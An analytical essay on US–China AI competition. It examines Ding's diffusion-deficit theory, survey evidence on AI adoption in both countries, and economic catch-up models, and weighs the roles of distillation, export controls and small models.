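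Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raised the related problem that Ding doesn't specify which kinds of training institution work, so a reader may judge a country's institutions good only because its technology spread. Ding replied that the institutions have changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but have kept the same function of widening the pool of engineers. That makes the theory coherent, but a forecaster would still need to know which institutions will serve that function for AI.

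Three industrial revolutions and the Soviet Union are too few cases to rule out other explanations. David Kang of the University of Southern California, for example, suggested that Japan's total output was never likely to match America's because its population was much smaller. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person.

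Ding replied that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency. He noted that Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s, while its total output reached 71 per cent. These figures can't both come from the same measure, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and 85 per cent of American output per person would then give a total of only about 43 per cent. The two figures probably use different ways of converting yen into dollars. If the total was only 43 per cent, Kang's objection is strong, and the Japanese case is weaker evidence about diffusion than Ding claims.

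Ding also tested part of his theory on a wider group of countries by comparing their training in software engineering with their use of computers. This gives some support to the claim that skills spread technology, but it doesn't test whether the spread of technology changes which country leads. The main evidence on that question is still the handful of historical cases.

Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the twentieth century's divergence in income to how much countries used technologies, which gives the theory some independent support. But they compare rich countries with the rest of the world over two centuries. Their results show that low use can keep a country poor, but they don't establish that a small difference in use decides which of two great powers leads.

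### Uses that don't need wide adoption

Some technologies give a country power even if few people use them. Ding accepts this and told the Senate that his argument concerns economic growth. He said measures of innovation may be the right ones for assessing military power, prestige and control over supply chains. A small team with the best AI system for finding flaws in software could threaten a rival's networks even if no factory in its own country used AI.

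Ding replied that armed forces also have a diffusion problem, because the first military to field an advanced system may take a long time to adopt it across all its branches. This is convincing for uses such as maintenance, logistics and planning, which require thousands of units to change how they work, but much less so for a cyber attack, which may need only one.

The country that owns a technology first may also gain a lasting advantage. Ding concedes that pioneers often adopt their own inventions faster, and that foreigners find it hard to absorb a technology without its developers' practical know-how. But he also cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, so even the most advanced economies depend on other countries' ideas.

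That estimate covers 135 years among countries that mostly traded with one another, but a leader can choose to withhold its technology. In the worked example, if A kept the technology from B for two years instead of seven months, B would need seven years to overtake, when a quarter of A's firms would be using it. B would never overtake if early use pushed A's rate of adoption above 0.7. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be such a case, because it can replace workers and help to spread itself. Forecasts that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI system will gain a decisive advantage depend on a similar assumption, that the leader's head start grows faster than its rivals can copy.

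## How widely is AI used in the United States and China?

Ding argues, using data from 2021 or earlier, that China has a diffusion deficit, meaning that it is better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Researchers have since measured AI use in both countries many times, and their figures range from 15 per cent to more than 97 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in whom they asked and what they counted as use.

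### American firms and workers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from 14 December 2025 to 3 May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months.

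Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In late 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. Forecasts from late 2025 were much closer. Just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21 per cent were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, a technology news site.

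The Census Bureau changed its question about business use of AI in November 2025. The old question covered only AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that used AI to write its advertisements could answer no. If the old and new figures are joined into one series, part of the apparent growth in AI use will come from the change in wording.

The main rate gives a firm with two employees the same weight as one with 200,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a special supplement to the same survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, and found that the 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers. The average firm that used AI had about twice as many workers as the average firm that didn't. The 14-point difference between the two rates is the covariance term in the Olley-Pakes decomposition,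 and it is positive because larger firms are more likely to use AI.

The 32 per cent includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI somewhere, whether or not they use it themselves. Yet in a separate survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). If both surveys are right, at least 9 per cent of workers were using AI at firms that reported no use. Some managers probably don't know that their staff use AI, or don't count it as use by the firm.

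*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent of whom said their firms actively used AI. Firm size alone cannot explain the difference from the Census Bureau's figure, which is only 32 per cent even when weighted by employment. The central banks and universities that ran the survey asked firms in all four countries identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026 (NBER, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). This is the best kind of international comparison, but the survey did not include China.

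### Chinese figures

The newest Chinese figures come from companies and universities, and most describe professionals or large firms. In late November 2026 the recruitment website Zhaopin, Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and others published a survey of professionals' use of chatbots, AI agents and companies' internal AI systems. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports that 97.5 per cent used such tools at least once a week and 47.8 per cent used them every day, up from 78.2 and 31.5 per cent a year earlier. A recruitment website is unlikely to reach many farmers or building workers, so these percentages don't describe the whole workforce.

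The same article cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG for the third quarter of 2026, in which 81 per cent of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 per cent of companies worldwide. The worldwide figure doesn't show the rate among American companies, and technology departments are where companies are most likely to use agents.

Many surveys of Chinese business are small and over-represent big companies. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* surveyed just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, and 44 per cent of their firms had more than 5,000 employees. Such surveys can show what large companies are doing, but their results don't generalise to the millions of small ones.

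*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares figures from three studies that covered both countries. The studies come from the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, the consultancy McKinsey, and Microsoft.

| Study | Published | What it measured | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83 | 65 |
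| McKinsey | March 2025 | Use of AI for work | 56 | 57 |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | People of working age using AI | 15.4 | 26.3 |

China comes out ahead of the United States, level with it or well behind, depending on the study. The results probably differ partly because SAS and Coleman Parkes surveyed organisations, likely including many large ones, while Microsoft estimated use across everyone of working age. McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. China seems to do best among big organisations and professionals and worst across its whole population. One would expect this if AI use varied more widely within China than within the United States, but the three studies are too different to prove that it does.

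A percentage also doesn't show how many people use AI. CSIS calculated from Microsoft's usage rates that China had about 150 million users and the United States about 58 million. An AI company looking for customers or data may care more about these totals, but the share of people using AI matters more for productivity.

### Heavy users without frontier models

Microsoft ranks economies by the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) placed the United States 21st, with 31.3 per cent. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), the United States was still 21st in the next edition, which covered 147 economies.

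The second-quarter figures below come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, and from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The last column shows how many of the 13 developers compared earlier on Epoch AI's capability scale are from each country.

| Country | Use, Q1 2026 (%) | Use, Q2 2026 (%) | Growth in odds of use (%) | Developers among the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
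| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 73.3 | 17 | 0 |
| South Korea | 37.1 | 40.6 | 16 | 0 |
| United States | 31.3 | 33.0 | 8 | 7 |
| Japan | 22.5 | 24.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Thailand | 12.4 | 13.4 | 9 | 0 |
| World | 17.8 | 18.8 | 7 | – |

Singapore came second with 64.3 per cent and has no developer among the 13 either. France, whose only developer on the list was about 17 months behind the frontier, was close to 50 per cent. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States leads in AI models by six to nine months. Even so, 20 economies use AI more widely.

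On a logistic adoption curve, the odds of use grow at a steady rate, so growth in the odds gives a fairer comparison between countries at different stages of adoption than growth in percentage points. The estimated odds in South Korea and the Emirates grew about twice as fast as in the United States, but one quarter's change is weak evidence about the long run.

City-sized economies have an advantage in rankings of national AI use because they have no poor rural regions to lower the average. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* accompanied a report that broke down American use by state and county for the first time. Comparing Singapore with San Francisco would be a better way to judge how well American cities adopt AI than comparing Singapore with the whole country.

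Microsoft's method creates a bigger problem for estimating AI use in China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the company takes anonymised usage data from its own platforms and scales it up to each country's working-age population. Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and parts of China. It also found that DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Its estimates are therefore least certain in some of the places where people rely most on Chinese models.

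Our World in Data notes that the measure also leaves out AI features built into other software. People who use AI only inside an office program or a company's own system aren't counted, which could lower the figures for countries where people mostly use AI that way.

### How heavily people and firms use it

Microsoft counts anyone who asked a chatbot one question in three months as a user, along with programmers who run AI agents all day. As with the older technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied, countries can look alike in how many people use AI but differ greatly in how much they use it.

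More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. In the Chinese survey of professionals, about half of the weekly users used AI every day. This suggests heavier use in China, but executives and professionals do different work, the Chinese survey was published about ten months later, and someone who uses AI daily may spend only a few minutes using it.

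Firms also vary in how far they have built AI into their work. In another Chinese report, by Zhaopin and Peking University, 59.7 per cent of companies had used "digital employees", AI systems that take on part of a job. Only 13.4 per cent had added them to their formal headcount and set them performance targets, Xinhua reports. About half had vague rules, or none, on who owns AI-generated intellectual property.

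In the United States, AI use rises steadily with firm size. About a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI, according to Census data up to 9 August 2026, which *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* presents by number of employees. The gap is smaller than one might expect for a new technology, perhaps because a small firm can start with a cheap subscription. But a firm counts as a user if it uses AI just once in one business function, and a large firm has many functions where that could happen. The gap could be much larger or smaller if the Census Bureau measured how much work AI did.

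Information, professional services, education and finance had the highest rates of AI use in the United States between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Agriculture, transport and construction had the lowest, and manufacturing was in the lower half. A country with more office work will therefore have a higher adoption rate even if each of its industries uses AI at the same rate as elsewhere. This raises the US rate relative to China's, because factories and farms employ a larger share of workers in China.

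### Does AI widen the gap between firms?

Economists find large productivity differences between firms in the same industry. AI could narrow them, because less productive firms can rent the same models as more productive ones, or widen them, if the more productive firms adopt AI sooner or get more out of it.

The evidence so far points towards a widening gap between firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 1,217 companies around the world and found that the leading 20 per cent captured 74 per cent of the economic gains from AI (*Global AI Performance Study China Report*, 2026). The average leader therefore gained about 11 times as much as the average among the other companies.

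The PwC figure probably exaggerates the effect of skill with AI. Large companies gain more money from the same percentage improvement. Companies can also struggle to measure what AI earns them. In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said returns were below expectations, and many could not clearly calculate them (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026). If PwC chose its leaders partly by their results, some of them may have had a lucky year.

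Higher productivity may also lead firms to use AI. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, so AI is very unlikely to be the reason productive firms were already ahead. More likely, those firms had the managers, data and money to try it sooner.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Even if the more productive factories gained that much and the others gained nothing, Syverson's ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile productivity among American factories would rise only from 1.92 to about 1.95. AI would have to raise productivity much more than these executives expect to change this spread noticeably.

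Younger firms used AI more than older ones, which could help narrow the gap between leading firms and the rest, because young firms often challenge established leaders. Andrews and colleagues thought weaker competition, including a falling share of young firms, had helped the leaders pull away. If AI makes it cheaper to start and run a company, it could reverse part of that, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

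### Does the diffusion deficit hold for AI?

Ding has kept to his theory. *Who will win the AI race?* (Good Authority, December 2025) presented his view that the race between the two countries depends less on innovation than on implementation. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked him whether China's strong technology companies and enthusiasm for open source might at last be closing its diffusion deficit. They also discussed how he might change the China chapter in a second edition of his book.

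Ding's fullest argument about AI itself is the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*, which cites evidence up to 2024. He argues that the main obstacles to wider AI use in China are weak business software and cloud computing, government controls on information, and too few people with AI skills. The controls look less serious now. Ding pointed to draft rules from 2023 that would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, and noted that the government had since relaxed some of them. Chinese developers have released many strong models, and nearly all the professionals in Zhaopin's survey use AI every week.

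#### Government policy and factories

AI Plus, the national programme behind the target of 70 per cent penetration by 2027, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers cared more about this than about building AI that can match people at most tasks. The target doesn't show that factories and hospitals are using AI, but a large study of AI companies gives some idea of where that might be happening.

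On 17 August 2026 the American think tank RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, a comparison of 1,181 AI developers. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) reprinted the text as *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, a headline that makes it sound like a survey of AI users. The researchers began with 26,629 companies that had hired machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared on model leaderboards, and then narrowed the list, according to Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). The table shows the share of each country's developers in each group.

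| Group | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Products that are purely software | 26 | 61 |
| Humanoid robots | 12 | 2 |
| Manufacturing | 30 | 15 |
| Transport | 26 | 15 |
| Health care | 17 | 28 |
| Scientific research | 5 | 10 |

More than half of the Chinese developers belonged to larger organisations such as electricity grid companies and carmakers, compared with 28.8 per cent of the American ones. About 16 per cent of the Chinese developers made AI only for their own use. A grid company that builds AI for itself is good evidence that AI has reached the electricity industry. But the dataset can't show how many factories use the products or how well the products work. It also counts a small start-up and a giant carmaker equally.

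Physical automation is the area where China has changed most from its description in Ding's earlier work, which said its businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots that year, up from 51.1 per cent in 2023 (ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*). China has about five times as many robots as the United States and about four times as many people, so it has about 1.3 times as many robots per person.

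A robot that repeats the same weld all day may use no AI, so these numbers are mainly evidence that Chinese firms can adopt expensive machinery on a large scale. Those firms would also give AI developers a large market if robots come to rely on AI. Chan expects American robotics companies to struggle to match China's production, although he thinks Tesla and Google's Waymo lead in self-driving technology.

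#### Open models and token counts

Huxiu reports that Chinese models cost a quarter to a fifth as much as American models of the same intelligence. Cheap models should help adoption most where customers pay for each use. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that most chatbots have a free version, so ordinary people may not notice the price difference.

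Open-weight models also avoid one of the obstacles Ding describes. Large state-owned companies in China have hesitated to put their data in an outside cloud, but they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. They would still need suitable chips and engineers to set it up, and a shortage of such engineers is the other obstacle Ding describes.

American firms can download the same models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. CSIS cites Airbnb, which relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and warns that comparisons of the two countries credit the United States with adoption that partly depends on Chinese models. Cheap open models therefore speed up the spread of AI in both countries. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that China also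 gains because wide use leads to better models, which leads to still wider use. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen.

Analysts often measure AI use by counting tokens, the fragments of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Token counts measure how heavily people use AI better than user counts do. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by leading models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to about the same as American models' share by April 2026, according to Huxiu's account of the RAND report.

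This figure measures which country's models customers chose, not where the customers were. An American start-up running Qwen adds to the Chinese share, while a Chinese factory that buys directly from Alibaba isn't counted. The count also depends on the kind of model, because models that reason at length use many more tokens for the same answer.

Token shares are also a poor guide to spending. If Chinese and American models each handled half the tokens and the Chinese ones cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token, Chinese developers would receive only 17 to 20 per cent of the spending. A high token share for Chinese models could mean that customers use them for routine work and pay more for American models to do difficult work.

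#### Software and skills

China's deficit is most likely to persist in business software. Ding's essay cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started projects to improve their operations with data-based predictions. An AI agent can't do much with a firm's orders and accounts if the firm keeps them on paper or in scattered spreadsheets. After the end of 2025, CSIS still found that the United States was well ahead in cloud computing and that slow cloud adoption made it harder for China to deploy and upgrade AI widely.

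Evidence on skills is older and less clear. Ding wrote that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and cited a Chinese government report of a shortage of five million. The high rates of weekly use among Chinese professionals don't refute Ding's claim, because using a chatbot takes much less training than building and installing AI systems, as practitioners do. But if AI tools keep getting easier to install, a shortage of engineers will matter less than it did for earlier technologies.

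Disappointing returns in China are weak evidence of a deficit, because firms elsewhere report similar results. Almost half of the executives in the September survey said returns were below expectations, but nine in ten in the four-country survey had seen no effect on productivity. Chinese companies are still increasing their spending. In a November 2026 survey of 200 executives by the consultancy Accenture, 57 per cent of firms planned to fund AI from new budgets (Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026)).

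The diffusion deficit therefore looks doubtful for large Chinese companies, professionals and factories, and more plausible for small firms and the population as a whole. Ding's theory is about the whole economy, so small firms matter to it. Asking a representative sample of Chinese firms the Census Bureau's question, and weighting the answers by employment, would test his claim better than any figures now available.

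## Does a country with many labs catch up faster?

China has built its AI models with many labs and a limited supply of chips. Whether having many labs helps it catch up depends on what determines the speed of catch-up. Economists have had a simple model of this since the 1960s.

### A model of catch-up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner. They thought education helped farmers judge which ideas would pay, and they described the process as

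dA/dt = c × (T − A)

T is the best known technology, A is the technology in use, and c is the catch-up rate, which rises with education. The follower improves faster when the gap is larger, because it has more to copy. Andrews and colleagues estimated a version of this equation for ordinary firms, with δ in place of c. For AI, T can stand for the American frontier on the ECI and A for the best Chinese model.

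Suppose the frontier rises by g points a year. Then

change in the gap per year = g − c × gap

A gap larger than g/c shrinks and a smaller one grows, so the gap settles at g/c. The lag is the gap divided by the frontier's speed, g, so it settles at (g/c)/g, or 1/c.

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, or 0.58 years, which implies a c of about 1.7 a year, so the follower closes about a seventh of the gap every month. To halve the lag to three and a half months, c would have to double to 3.4. The shortest and longest lags since 2023, four and 14 months, would correspond to a c of 3.0 and 0.86.

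The lag doesn't depend on how fast the frontier moves. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the gap would grow from about 8 points to 16, but the follower would still be seven months behind. A change in c affects the lag gradually. If c halved, the lag would eventually double to 14 months, but after a year it would have reached only about 11.

Nelson and Phelps assumed that the frontier grows by a constant percentage, which makes the lag slightly shorter than 1/c. The simpler version suits the ECI, which has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

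### What the model leaves out

In this model the follower learns everything from the leader. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) applied the model to countries and added each country's own progress. If the follower gains r points a year from its own research, the lag becomes (1 − r/g)/c. A follower that could progress at half the frontier's speed alone would need a c of only 0.86 to stay seven months behind.

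The present lag can't show whether China only copies the frontier or could also advance on its own, but an American slowdown would. If the frontier stopped, a follower that only copies would still be about 1.5 points behind after a year. A follower that could advance on its own at half the frontier's previous speed would pass it in about ten months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips and distillation.

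Benhabib and Spiegel also showed that a follower can fall away altogether. In Nelson and Phelps' equation, every follower ends up growing as fast as the leader, however far behind it is. In the alternative, called logistic diffusion, copying gets harder when the gap is very wide:

growth rate of A = r + c × (1 − A/T)

Here r and c are growth rates. The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the follower can't grow faster than r + c. If the leader grows faster than that, the gap widens forever.

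The logistic version was a better fit to data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with American productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the threshold was estimated from the same data.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of schooling is probably chips and engineers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, asserts that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively. If so, a country below that minimum couldn't catch up by copying, and tighter export controls could have a much larger effect once they pushed a country below it.

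### Published methods, open weights and staff

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. Copying published methods can be quick. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months.

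Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. Without other shortcuts, that limits c to about 4 a year. Leaders also read their followers' papers, so a published method can raise T as well as A.

Open weights mainly speed up copying within China, because the best American models are closed. For example, Z.ai has used DeepSeek's sparse attention. Copying this way depends on companies' release policies, which change. Baidu favoured closed models until DeepSeek's success persuaded it to open one, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are moving away from open release.

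Staff moves between China and the United States probably favour the United States. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These figures don't cover moves between Chinese companies, which could also spread methods within China.

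### Distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, a practice called distillation. It alleges that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. Chan (2026) says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hide their origin. Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (July 2026) that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls, partly because of distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compete with the developers they accuse.

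Account records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, but not how much the resulting models improved. The best evidence of improvement comes from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier mathematics problems, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
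|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on AIME and GPQA, so distillation transfers some skills to a small model much better than others. DeepSeek also had full access to R1, while a company that sees only Claude's text answers has less to distill from.

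Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's distillation took about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't remove it. Developers still have to train models by trial and error to make them good at long tasks, and a leader can keep its strongest model private.

An indirect test for distillation is to compare models on subjects that American models refuse to discuss, since nobody can easily distil an answer that a model won't give. scaling01 predicted that distilled models would be weak at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tests that Z.ai reported itself, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Distillation would explain this gap, but so would tuning to the public coding tests.

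The strongest sign that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American companies made it harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, though this explanation comes from one anonymous source. Z.ai still made progress, releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November instead, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Chan's view, that distillation is real but doesn't fully explain China's progress, fits this evidence better than Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers stay close only through talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation.

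### Computing power and export controls

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's figures. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese-made chips supplied about 41 per cent of China's market in 2025, according to Chan, but Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have only 4 per cent of the total processing power of Nvidia's.

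Export controls have not yet caused a lasting increase in the lag. Epoch AI thinks this is because the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. Chinese companies have smuggled in some chips and rented others abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets those data centres by requiring licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that losing that access entirely could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to 12 or more.

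Chan argues that controls slow China for now but also push it to build its own chip industry, which could make the controls less effective later. In the catch-up model, c would fall at first and then recover. Data on the lag alone couldn't distinguish that path from controls that never worked well, because the lag responds slowly.

### More attempts or divided chips

Having many developers could raise c because a country needs only one of them to reproduce an advance. Suppose each developer needs 12 months on average to find the right method, plus three months for a training run. If a developer's chance of finding the method is the same every month and the developers work independently, the first of n developers finds it after 12/n months on average.

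That assumes each new developer brings its own chips. If the country has a fixed number of chips, each developer gets a smaller share as more developers join, and its search takes longer. The table gives the average time in months until the first developer has a finished model.

| Developers | Chips don't affect the search | A quarter of the chips doubles the search time | Half the chips doubles the search time |
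|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.9 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 15 |

Splitting a country's chips among more developers helps as long as a developer with half as many chips takes less than twice as long to catch up. Beyond that point, the country would do better with fewer developers. Real developers share ideas and try similar things, so extra attempts help less than in the table.

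A larger field also means more frequent releases, so a backward-looking lag has less time to grow between them. With one developer releasing every six months, the average lag is three months longer than on release day. Four equally good developers with evenly spaced releases would cut that difference to about three weeks.

Copying between labs in the same country narrows the gap between them but doesn't by itself improve the country's best model. When Z.ai adopts DeepSeek's method, for example, China's best model improves only if Z.ai uses the time it saved to solve something else and publishes the result.

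Some evidence suggests that having more labs helps. The leading Chinese developer has changed often since January 2025, so a country that had backed only one of them would have been further behind for much of that time. A good follower may also be able to do a lot with few chips. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing power used for xAI's Grok 4 is about 120 times the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only 2.4 points lower on the ECI, though Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient.

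Other evidence suggests that dividing chips among many labs slows progress. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so the search for new methods does depend on chips. Most of the major advances, including reasoning models, also came from companies with plenty of computing power.

Between December 2025 and September 2026, China's best model got about three months closer to the frontier, while the number of Chinese developers within 14 points of the frontier rose by one. This doesn't show whether having more labs helped China catch up, because one more developer could hardly have caused such a change, and distillation and rented chips may have contributed.

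A better test would list each major advance, when each developer reproduced it, and how many chips that developer had. If the developer with the most chips usually succeeded first, a country would gain little from having more labs. If first successes were spread across many developers, more attempts would be worth the cost.

The November restrictions are a cruder test, and early results suggest that having many labs gives a country little protection against a shortage that affects all of them. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes delays at DeepSeek as well as Z.ai. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent expects its next model to be late and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028.

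### Do small models catch up with large ones?

If extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains, followers with few chips might catch up anyway. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue for this using loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They take a standard formula:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the computing used in training, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing removes. A "meek" developer always spends $1,000, while a frontier developer starts at $1,000 and multiplies its investment by 3.57 every year. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both developers. The frontier developer's effective computing therefore grows about 14-fold a year.

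By their formula, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the frontier developer has more than 300,000 times as much computing power, and to about 0.01 after twenty. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after about nine years.

Gundlach and colleagues' data support this only partly. Cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. But when the researchers grouped models by size instead of price, which is closer to what their theory describes, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that the result holds for models that learn from their own trial and error, or in contests where a small edge decides who wins.

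*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the first paper, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the metric. It proves that the gap closes on any metric with an upper limit, provided more computing never lowers the score. If the metric has no limit and grows regularly, the gap closes only when the metric grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow rate, where C is the amount of computing.

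| Metric | Upper limit | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Yes, a minimum error | Closes |
| Percentage score on a benchmark | Yes, 100 | Closes |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Yes, 100 per cent | Closes |
| Length of task a model can complete | No | Grows |
| Reliability, counted in nines (99%, 99.9%) | No | Grows |
| Odds of beating a fixed opponent, in games without draws | No | Grows |

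The same ability can appear in both halves of the table. If an engineer checks an AI agent's work every few hours, the agent's success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. But an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep gaining from the strongest model. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the gap has closed for beating humans at chess, although the best chess programs still beat weaker ones.

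Capability indexes built with item response theory, such as the ECI, tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. They have no upper limit, so the gap between two developers' scores doesn't close if the leader's computing power keeps growing faster.

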